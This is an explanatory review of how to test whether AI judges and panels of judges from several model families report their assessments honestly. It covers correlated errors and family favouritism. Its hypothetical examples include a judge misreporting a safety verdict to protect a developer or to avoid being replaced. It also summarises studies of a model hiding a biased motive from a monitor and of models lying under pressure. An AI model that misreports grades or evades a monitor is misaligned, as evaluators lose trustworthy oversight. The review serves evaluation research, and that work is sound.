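# Verifying honest reporting by AI judges and multi-model evaluation panels

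## What an honest report by an AI judge is

An AI judge is a language model that grades, compares or classifies the output of an AI system. Researchers use AI judges when there is more to grade than human experts have time for. For example, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records. Each result needed four scores, for a total of more than 10,000. Three AI judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, did the scoring.

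A panel is a set of judges that grade the same item, together with a rule for combining their verdicts. A model family is a group of models from one developer or one line of descent that therefore share training data, methods or weights. Evaluators often mix families in a panel, hoping that judges with different origins will make different mistakes.

People who rely on a panel of AI judges may want to know whether a verdict is correct and also whether it is honest, meaning that it matches what the judge itself takes to be true of the item. Honesty is harder to check because an outsider can see the verdict and often look up the truth, but cannot directly observe what the judge takes to be true.

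### How a judge and a panel reach a verdict

An AI judge's prompt contains the output to grade, called the item, and a rubric, which sets out the criteria and the permitted verdicts. It may also contain a reference answer or a few examples of finished gradings. The judge replies with a verdict or score, which is its report, and often with a rationale, the reasons it writes down. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes three common arrangements: the judge scores one output alone, picks the better of two, or works through a checklist of narrower questions. Some prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning before the score.

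In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed the mixed panel to counter a single judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. They combined three small models of the time, from Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. They evaluated the panel by its agreement with people, so the experiment did not test honesty.

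If r₁, …, rₙ are the reports of n judges, the panel's score is R = f(r₁, …, rₙ), where f is the voting rule. For yes-or-no verdicts, f is usually the majority. For numerical scores, it is usually the mean or the median, and the choice can matter. If three judges score an answer 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 but the mean is 0.67. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' scores. When one judge comes from the same vendor as the model under test, the benchmark excludes that judge and averages the other two scores. Across 168,383 sets of three scores, switching from median to mean would have moved more than half the scores by over 0.05 in the two categories that call for the most professional judgment.

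Honesty is a property of each judge's report, not of the panel's combined score. Three honest judges can produce a combined score of 0.67 that matches none of their assessments. If a panel of three takes the median, one dishonest report may not change the result, but two in the same direction determine it. How much a larger or more varied panel helps also depends on whether its judges' errors are correlated, as they were in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

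### Truth, assessment, report and rationale

The truth about the item, y, is the verdict that a correct application of the rubric would give. The judge's assessment, s, is what the judge itself takes to be true of the item, as far as any test can reveal it. The judge gives a report, r, and a rationale, e. The report is honest if r = s and accurate if r = y.

An assessment is correct when s = y. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system in that state "undeluded" and distinguishes this from being "honest" or "truthful". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses "accuracy" for the match between a model's belief and the truth, so its accuracy figures describe s, whereas "accurate" here describes the report, r. It also follows the philosophical tradition in treating intent to mislead as part of lying. Honesty in the sense used here requires only r = s, so a report that differs from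 the judge's assessment is dishonest whether or not the judge intended to mislead.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the definition precise. An answer is honest if it names the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen wrongly signal offside and he follows them, his call is honest but false, because he lacked information. Another referee mistakenly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he disregards their correct report and rules a good goal offside. His call is also honest but false, because his model of the situation was wrong. An AI judge can be honest and wrong for either reason.

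Consider a borderline case of the kind that safety evaluations produce. A user asks a chatbot how to get into a locked car. The chatbot recommends a locksmith, describes in general terms how a wedge and a rod work, and adds one detail about keeping the alarm from sounding. Under the rubric, the judge should mark an answer "unsafe" if it gives real help to a thief. Suppose that specialists, after careful study, conclude that the alarm detail gives a thief real help. Then y is "unsafe", and four outcomes are possible.

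| Assessment (s) | Report (r) | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | yes | yes |
| safe | safe | yes | no |
| unsafe | safe | no | no |
| safe | unsafe | no | yes |

In the second row, the judge misses the significance of the alarm detail and reports its mistaken assessment. The third row worries evaluators most. It might arise if the judge reported "safe" because it had read in the prompt that an "unsafe" verdict would lead the developer to withdraw the chatbot. The fourth row might arise if the prompt contained a threat to replace the judge for every unsafe answer it let through. The judge assesses the answer as safe but reports "unsafe" to avoid being replaced, and the answer happens to be unsafe.

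An evaluator who knows only r and y cannot tell the first row from the fourth, or the second from the third. Nor do averages help. Let p be the probability that the judge's assessment is correct and h the probability that it reports its assessment, and suppose for simplicity that the two are independent. With two possible verdicts, a misreport of a wrong assessment lands on the truth, so

accuracy = ph + (1 − p)(1 − h).

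A judge with p = 0.90 that misreports one verdict in twenty is right 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86), the same as a judge with p = 0.86 that never misreports. If all of the first judge's misreports concerned one developer's products, they could decide a ranking, and this could not be detected from the accuracy figure.

Accuracy and honesty coincide in a special case. Friedl and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if an agent's observations are enough to identify the right answer, then above some threshold of capability its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. In that case, checking accuracy also checks honesty. This approach is poorly suited to borderline items, because the rubric and the text often leave the answer open.

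The question is also ambiguous about the form of the report. Suppose the judge puts the probability that the car answer is unsafe at 0.55. The honest report is "unsafe" if the rubric calls for a best guess, but if it calls for a probability, 0.55 is honest and 0.95 is not. A test of honesty therefore has to specify the form of the report before making any comparison.

### Properties that people mistake for honesty

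Consistency across runs is different from honesty. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers, then compare them again in the opposite order. The verdict reversed in 55.4% of the pairs. Prompt wording can have a large effect too. Verga and colleagues raised GPT-4's agreement with human graders on one set of questions from 0.52 to 0.73 just by rewriting its instructions and adding examples (the scale corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). These judges are unreliable, but if the order of the answers changes a judge's assessment, and each report matches its assessment at the time, every report is honest. A judge can also be perfectly consistent without being honest, for example by marking everything "safe" regardless of its assessment.

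A judge can follow the voting procedure and still report something other than its assessment. In the hospital evaluation, the three judges scored independently and without knowing which model had produced which output. Such rules keep judges from influencing one another and from recognising whose work they are grading, but they don't ensure that a judge reports what it concluded. In some technical fields, however, "honest" means only following the protocol.

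Impartiality is a third property, and a judge can be honest without it. When Awuni and colleagues held the family of the answer fixed and compared judges, judges from each of the four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This bias was closely related to the probability the judge's own model assigned to the text, and adjusting for that probability reduced the bias by 61%, a figure they treat as descriptive rather than causal. The judge may rate familiar text as better and report that rating accurately, but the experiment does not rule out that it assesses the text fairly and then slants its report. The harm to someone choosing between two products is the same either way, but the remedies differ, because changing the judge may fix partiality, while fixing a misreport requires changing whatever causes it.

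Finally, an honest verdict may come with a rationale that does not explain it. The judge of the car answer might mark it "unsafe" because of the alarm detail but write that the tone was irresponsible. Here r = s, but e gives the wrong reason. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a more troubling case, in which other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded a preference for certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, without revealing that nationality was the reason. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model was concealing something or had picked up a reflex.

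### Whether a judge has an assessment to report

All of this assumes that s exists. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. On this view, the process involves no beliefs about what the words mean and no intention to communicate. If so, there is no s for a verdict to match, and the condition r = s is empty.

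One reply uses a weaker definition of belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that belief depends on stable patterns of behaviour, whatever mechanism produces them. It finds such patterns in simple choices and concludes that the models have a weak form of belief, limited to the decision at hand.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a similar idea more rigorously. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number between 0 and 1, interpreted as a degree of belief, underlies all 16 answers. If this interpretation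 is right, the number inferred from the probability answers should predict the decisions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but they were much less accurate for weaker models.

None of these tasks involved grading AI output, so the result applies to judges only by analogy. It also establishes belief only in a predictive sense, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every number and still deny that the models believe anything. The predictive sense is enough for checking a judge. If a judge's answers to many questions about an item are consistent with one another, a verdict that conflicts with them needs explaining, whichever philosophical account of belief is right.

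The objection still holds for items on which no pattern exists. Ren and colleagues allow for this in their benchmark by recording "no belief" instead of a lie when a model's answers to neutral questions contradict one another. A test of judges needs the same category, because a judge without a stable assessment of the car answer cannot misreport it. Borderline items will probably fall into this category more often than clear ones.

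### Three stand-ins for the assessment

Since nobody can observe s directly, every test of honesty puts something observable in its place.

The tester can use the judge's **verdict in a neutral setting** as s, and compare it with the judge's verdict on the same item when the verdict has consequences. Ren and colleagues use this design for factual statements. They ask a model for a fact three times without pressure, sometimes adding two indirect questions, and then put it in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as writing publicity for a client. Ten well-known models of early 2025 contradicted their own neutral answers in 27% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Larger models held more correct beliefs but were no more honest. As a check, the researchers took GPT-4o out of the scenario and asked whether its previous statement had been true. Its replies agreed with their labels in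 84% of cases.

The neutral verdict misleads if describing the consequences changes the judge's assessment. A note that the chatbot's developer has a record of safety violations raises the stakes, but it is also evidence about the chatbot. Smith and colleagues found that telling Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, apparently changed its belief about its identity, so a false statement about that identity might be better classed as honest. A judge may also treat a staged high-stakes version as fiction and give a verdict that it would not give in earnest. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the scenarios from *The MASK Benchmark* and asked who was most likely to have written them, it very often named an AI safety researcher. A judge that is dishonestly lenient in both settings also passes, because it gives the same verdict twice.

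**The answer to a separate question in a fresh context.** The tester opens a new conversation, with no panel, no vote and none of the judge's earlier text, and asks how likely it is that the car answer breaks the rubric. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, one stated probability from the best models had more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined, which is some reason to trust a single question of this kind. Testers can also use this method to check a rationale.

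Its weakness is that the judge may form a new assessment in a new conversation. Current models reason at length before they answer, and chance affects every step. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage came before. A judge that reasoned its way to "safe" in the panel and to "unsafe" in the new conversation may therefore have been honest both times. Weaker models' decisions also shifted when the same problem appeared as a bet or as a table of costs, so a gap between a stated probability and a verdict may reflect a poor grasp of the scale. A judge that is maintaining a falsehood may repeat it when asked again, and Smith and colleagues regard questioning as least dependable in that situation.

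As an AI judge processes text, its layers compute large arrays of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to infer from these activations whether the judge represents a statement as true, or whether it is about to deceive. This method does not depend on trusting what the judge says, but it does require access to the model's internals, which commercial developers seldom give to outsiders.

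Probes for misreports are hard to build and test because researchers need cases that are certainly honest and cases that are certainly not, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them. In many of the available examples of deception, the model is following instructions, playing a part or responding to a trigger from training. A probe that detects these may miss a deliberate misreport. Researchers can label a case clearly when the model's written reasoning states an intent to deceive, but this method leaves out every case in which the model deceives without stating that intent.

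Labels can be ambiguous in a related way even when they are all correct. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns to tell good code from bad using a human engineer's labels. Even if the engineer labels every training example correctly, the model could learn either which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct. These differ only on code too subtle for the engineer to assess correctly. A probe trained on human safety labels seems to have the same problem. On a borderline answer, it might recover what a typical human grader would think, which could differ from the judge's own assessment.

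### What "verifying a judge" can mean

People use the phrase for three separate comparisons.

One check is to compare the verdict, r, with the truth, y. For the car answer, the evaluator sees whether the judge's verdict matches the specialists' finding. This measures accuracy, but it requires an established answer, which is often what the evaluator needs the judge to provide.

Another check compares the record with what the evaluator ran. An evaluator might publish that a certain model, using a certain rubric, marked the car answer "safe", after substituting a cheaper model, editing the rubric after the run, or repeating the run until it produced a convenient verdict. Checking the record can expose all of this without knowing y or s. A clean record shows where the verdict came from, but the verdict can still be dishonest.

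The remaining comparison, between the report r and the assessment s, is the only one that concerns honesty. In practice, the tester compares r with a stand-in for s. If the judge reports "safe" to the panel but puts the probability of a violation near 0.9 in repeated fresh conversations, the tester has evidence of a misreport. This evidence is weaker if the new conversations could have changed the assessment.

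## What judges from different model families add to a panel

Evaluators who mix model families in a panel usually hope that the judges will err independently, so that the majority will usually outvote whichever judge is wrong. They also hope that favouritism will cancel out, because a judge that favours its own developer's products votes alongside judges that lean elsewhere. Neither benefit would make the judges honest, but both are worth measuring because they are the usual reasons for trusting a mixed panel.

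### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for independent errors rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n voters, where n is odd, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, and the votes are independent once the right answer is fixed. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (n + 1)/2 to n,

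where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78% of the time. Nine such judges reach 90%, and twenty-five reach 98%.

The assumption that each judge does better than chance can fail on borderline items. If a subtle detail misleads most judges, the probability p that a judge is right is below one half for that item, and a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong verdict.

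Independence is the more demanding premise. It requires that one judge's error on an item not make another judge's error more likely. Independent judges can still agree often, since good judges agree whenever they are both right. But if one judge misses the significance of the alarm detail in the answer about the locked car, a second judge must be no more likely than usual to miss it. Two models that learned about cars and locks from much the same text may well both miss it.

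### From correlated errors to effective votes

The statistician Leslie Kish dealt with a similar problem in survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers and a thousand interviews may therefore carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. His formula, applied to a panel of k judges, is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here n_eff is the effective number of votes and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. To find φ, the evaluator scores each judge 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right, correlates the scores for each pair of judges, and averages the results.

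The formula comes from the variance of an average. If k quantities each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent quantities has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives n_eff. A panel of k judges therefore has k effective votes when φ = 0 and one when φ = 1.

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.391 have n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Three judges with the same correlation have 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68, so tripling the panel adds half an effective vote. As the number of judges k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

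With an error correlation of 0.391, two judges are wrong together more often than if their errors were independent. Suppose each judge is wrong on 32.5% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 11%. With φ = 0.391, both are wrong on 19%, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 59% of the time.

### An experiment with nine judges

These values of k and φ come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested judges from seven families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was natural language inference, in which the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third of the three datasets, the judge instead chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset.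 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. A further test used 1,000 pairs of AI answers from the RewardBench benchmark, in which the judge picks the better answer in each pair.

Kohli simulated how the panel would have performed if its judges had voted independently. The simulation used tables of how often each judge gave each label when a given label was correct, with separate tables for items on which people agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. For each item, it drew each judge's vote at random from that judge's table, independently of the other votes, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated judges were individually as accurate as the real ones but had no tendency to err together, except that they found the same items hard.

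| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (two hypotheses) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (two AI answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on the first dataset, which is within the noise, and did worse than its best member on the others. It also scored 7 to 22 points below the simulated independent panel.

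All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. If judges of this quality made errors independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, as the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items its judges disagreed on.

Item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, seems to explain only a small part of these correlations. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which breaks any other link between judges, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. However, this measure would still count an item as easy if it were easy for people but hard for language models in general, and the judges seem to share weaknesses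 of this kind. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and in about half of their errors on those items they saw a contradiction where people saw none.

Mixing families made little difference to the correlation. The two OpenAI judges had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta judges 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, that panel of seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven drawn from the nine judges. The experiment had only two same-family pairs, so it gives a rough estimate of how much a shared developer adds to the correlation. On RewardBench, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was more than twice as large.

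The usual adjustments did not help either. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the randomness of the output left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli estimated that a panel of people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three inference datasets, about twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated this panel by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100. This treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it ignores any habits that particular people share. The comparison also measures people against a standard set by their own majority.

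That standard matters for the AI judges too. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer, and on 22 of these items no label had the support of half the annotators. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The inference tasks also differ from most judging because the judges give one-word labels to short sentences and don't evaluate AI output. RewardBench is closer to ordinary use and gave a similar effective number of votes. Kohli notes that the correlation could differ for code review or for grading long answers. Borderline safety verdicts are even less like the tasks tested, because they depend on how a judge reads a rubric.

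### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

When two judges are wrong about the same item in different ways, their votes do not reinforce each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline because test writers include wrong options meant to tempt, but the excess is large.

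Kim and colleagues then examined what predicts this agreement. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 2 more points of agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. On the larger one, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture each had a larger association, about 7 points, but more accurate models still agreed more even when they shared neither. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

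Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. This is a problem for panels because evaluators naturally choose the strongest models they can afford, and those appear to be the models for which switching developers adds the least independence.

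These shared errors are more plausibly mistakes than misreports, since nothing in the tasks gave a model a reason to misreport.

### What a panel still gains

The best single judge is a hard standard for a panel to meet, and evaluators usually lack the correct answers they would need to identify that judge. In Kohli's experiment, the average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items and the panel on 72.0%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average. A panel protects against an unlucky choice of judge even when it has only two effective votes.

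*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) has a pool of models write test questions, answer them and grade the answers. On three tasks with independent quality measures, the correlation between a judge's scores and those measures ranged from −0.04 for the worst of four judges to 0.31 for the best. For the average of the four judges' scores, it was 0.24. The best judge varied by task, so an evaluator could not safely have picked it beforehand.

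Apartsin and Aperstein claim that a panel's reliability depends more on vendor diversity than on size. Their evidence supports only part of this. They started with the two judges that agreed most and added the other two one at a time, and a standard index of agreement fell from 0.70 to 0.45 and then to 0.40. This shows that adding judges that disagree with the rest lowers the panel's agreement. But the four judges were two OpenAI models and two very small open models, and the experiment never varied the mix of vendors while holding judge quality fixed. The index also measures agreement between judges, so errors they share would raise it.

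In their test with stronger judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 573 answers to science questions with known solutions, and all three gave the same accuracy mark to every answer. The panel's marks had a correlation of 0.86 with the truth, but so did each judge's marks alone, so the second and third vendors added nothing to the score on clear questions like these.

Apartsin and Aperstein also weighted each judge by how well it agreed with the others, which requires no correct answers. When they added six judges that scored at random to the panel of four, this method gave the random judges little weight. The panel's correlation with the quality measures stayed at 0.25, whereas with a plain average it fell to 0.16. But like Condorcet's theorem, the method needs the judges' errors to be independent. When five bad judges shared a single systematic error, they became the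 consensus, received all the weight and inverted the ranking.

Another approach is to accept the correlation between judges' votes and use it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the votes with a formula from the physics of magnets. Each judge has its own tendency to vote "yes", and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to vote alike. If the couplings depend on the right answer, as the model allows, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about that answer.

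Suppose that safe and unsafe answers are equally common and that judge 1 is right 70% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 each vote "unsafe" half the time whatever the truth, but they agree with each other on 90% of safe answers and only 10% of unsafe ones. If judge 1 votes "safe" and the other two vote "unsafe", the majority vote is "unsafe". But this pattern has probability 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315 if the answer is safe and 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 if it is unsafe, so the odds are 21 to 1 that the answer is safe. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in extreme cases of this kind, a method that assumes the judges are independent never improves on guessing the more common label, however many judges it has, while a method that uses the pattern of agreement becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

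The method also did well with real judges, although they need not behave so conveniently. A conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues gives results for judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on three tasks. Modelling the dependence between judges raised accuracy over a weighted vote that assumes independence, from 82.0% to 91.2% for the relevance of search results, from 69.4% to 79.2% for toxic content, and from 73.7% to 80.1% for the quality of summaries. Most of the gain came from a simpler version of the model in which the couplings do not depend on the right answer.

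Kohli's results were less encouraging. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the votes alone, recovered at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third vote from the panel, but did not test the coupling model, so the conclusion is broader than the evidence. However, part of the coupling model's advantage may come from a weak baseline, since one method that assumes independence did worse than a plain majority in Kohli's experiment (70.7% against 72.0%). The two sets of results also come from different tasks and judges, so they do not settle how much information a better rule can recover.

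In the poster's results for toxic content, the task closest to safety grading, the average coupling was 0.44 to 0.57 between judges from the same developer and 0.30 between judges from different developers. The difference was much smaller for search relevance, and for summaries the two DeepSeek judges were slightly less coupled than judges from different developers. A mixed panel may therefore gain more independence on some kinds of item than on others, and an evaluator would have to measure the gain on the items in question.

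### How far judges favour their own family

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour their own family's answers, in an experiment designed to separate favouritism from quality. They took answers to 194 prompts from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers. A family's support from a judge is the share of its comparisons that it won, with a comparison counted as half a win if swapping the order reversed the verdict.

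Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by holding the answers fixed and comparing judges. Qwen's answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 from the other three, a lift of 0.076. Yi's received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others, also a lift of 0.076. The average lift over the four families was 0.067, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for answer length or blind human ratings of quality. Checking whether a judge supports its own family more than the others is less reliable, because the result mostly reflected how strong each family's answers were. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest, so the Qwen judge looked heavily biased, with 0.62 for Qwen and an average of 0.46 for the rest, while the Yi judge looked neutral.

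The Yi judge's apparent favouritism may come from random voting. A judge that picked winners at random would give every family a support of about 0.5. The Yi judge gave Yi almost exactly that, while the other judges rated Yi's answers below 0.5. The Yi judge also reversed 53% of its verdicts when the order changed, which is consistent with random voting. Random voting cannot explain the results for Gemma or Llama, whose judges rated their own families above 0.5 and higher than the other judges did.

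Goel and colleagues asked whether judges also favour models from other families that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in two forms. The multiple-choice form showed how accurate each model was and how closely its answers matched those of each of nine judges. In the open form the models wrote their own answers, and the judges marked these right or wrong without seeing a solution. Similarity was the amount by which two models agreed beyond chance,

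κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. For every judge, models that were more similar to it received higher marks, and this held after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice form and the Llama model 51%.

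A judge can show this kind of favouritism without having any preference. If it has no solution to consult, it compares the answer with what it would have said, so it passes wrong answers that match its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues showed this directly by using one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated stronger models because it could not credit correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

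Earlier research probably exaggerated self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that researchers usually look for it where the judge chose its own answer over a better one from a rival. The judge often finds these questions hard and might choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Their control replaces the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and keeps the rival's answer the same. They count only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

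Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experimental designs, this control removed 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. For example, on a set of general instructions, a small Qwen judge gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The remaining 10.4% of the effect was unevenly spread, and some of the larger models kept a sizeable bias. On one set of exam questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points, though this figure rests on only 58 questions.

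This correction does not apply directly to the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, because their judges never saw their own answers and comparing judges already removes differences in answer quality. It does suggest that an average lift of 6.7 points is more typical than the large figures from uncontrolled tests. Some evaluations find less bias, such as *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the behaviour of 24 models and reported negligible bias towards other Claude models.

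Even a small boost from a judge in the same model family as a competitor can decide a close comparison. When Awuni and colleagues replaced a balanced panel with one that included a judge from the same family as one of the two competitors, 18.5% of the pairwise results changed.

### When mixing cancels favouritism

Whether a mixed panel removes favouritism depends on how the judges' biases combine. Suppose that two products, one from family A and one from family B, both deserve a score of 0.60, that a judge adds 0.09 to any answer it favours, and that the panel takes the mean of the judges' scores.

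| Panel | Product A | Product B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, from family A | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Judges from A, B and C, each favouring its own family | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Judges from A, C and D, each favouring its own family | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Judges from C, D and E, all favouring A's style | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

In the second panel, the favouritism cancels in the comparison between A and B because each product has one judge from its own family. Both scores are still 0.03 too high, which would put them ahead of an equally good product from a developer with no judge on the panel. In the third panel, mixing judges reduces A's advantage to a third. In the fourth, no judge shares a family with either product, yet the panel is exactly as partial as a single judge. The similarity that Goel and colleagues measured could produce this result, or judges from every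 family could share a leniency that does.

A's advantage over B is the average, across judges, of how much each leans towards A minus how much it leans towards B. It disappears only if these differences sum to zero. Including one judge from each family is not enough if some judges favour their own family more strongly than others do. If one judge favours its family by 8.4 points and another favours its own by 3.4, the extremes that Awuni and colleagues found, the average still gives the first family an advantage of 2.5 points. Using the median instead of the mean does not remove a leaning that most of the panel shares.

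Judges' biases sometimes cancel out. In *CoEval*, one judge tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18 with length) and another tended to give them higher scores (+0.23). The correlation for the panel's average score was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Apartsin and Aperstein caution that the judges that scored longer answers lower were both the stronger models and the ones from OpenAI. They therefore attribute the cancellation to opposing biases and treat vendor diversity as a convenient proxy for them.

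An evaluator can instead drop any judge that shares a developer with the product it is grading, as *DLawBench* does. Apartsin and Aperstein tried this on their own rankings, and no ranking changed. In the table, it would return both products' scores to 0.60 in the second and third panels. But different judges would then grade different products, which matters if some judges are stricter. If the judge from A in the second panel marked everything 0.10 lower than the others did, product B would score 0.55 from the judges from A and C, while product A would score 0.60 from the judges from B and C.

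Dropping judges that share a developer with a product wouldn't change the fourth panel, because it has none. The problem isn't visible in the scores either, since all three judges agree that A is better. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to check the marks each judge gives each model, which would expose the advantage where such questions exist.

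## Why agreement among different judges does not show honesty

Suppose nine judges from nine developers all mark the same chatbot answer "safe". Their agreement does not show that they are honest, even though nine unrelated models seem unlikely to tell the same falsehood. Correlated errors weaken the inference from agreement to honesty, but it also has a more basic flaw, which would remain even if the judges' errors were completely independent.

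### What votes can reveal

A judge is honest if its report, r, states its assessment, s, and its model family does not determine whether it does. A panel of nine models from nine developers is dishonest if none of them reports its assessment, whereas nine copies of one model form an honest panel if they all do.

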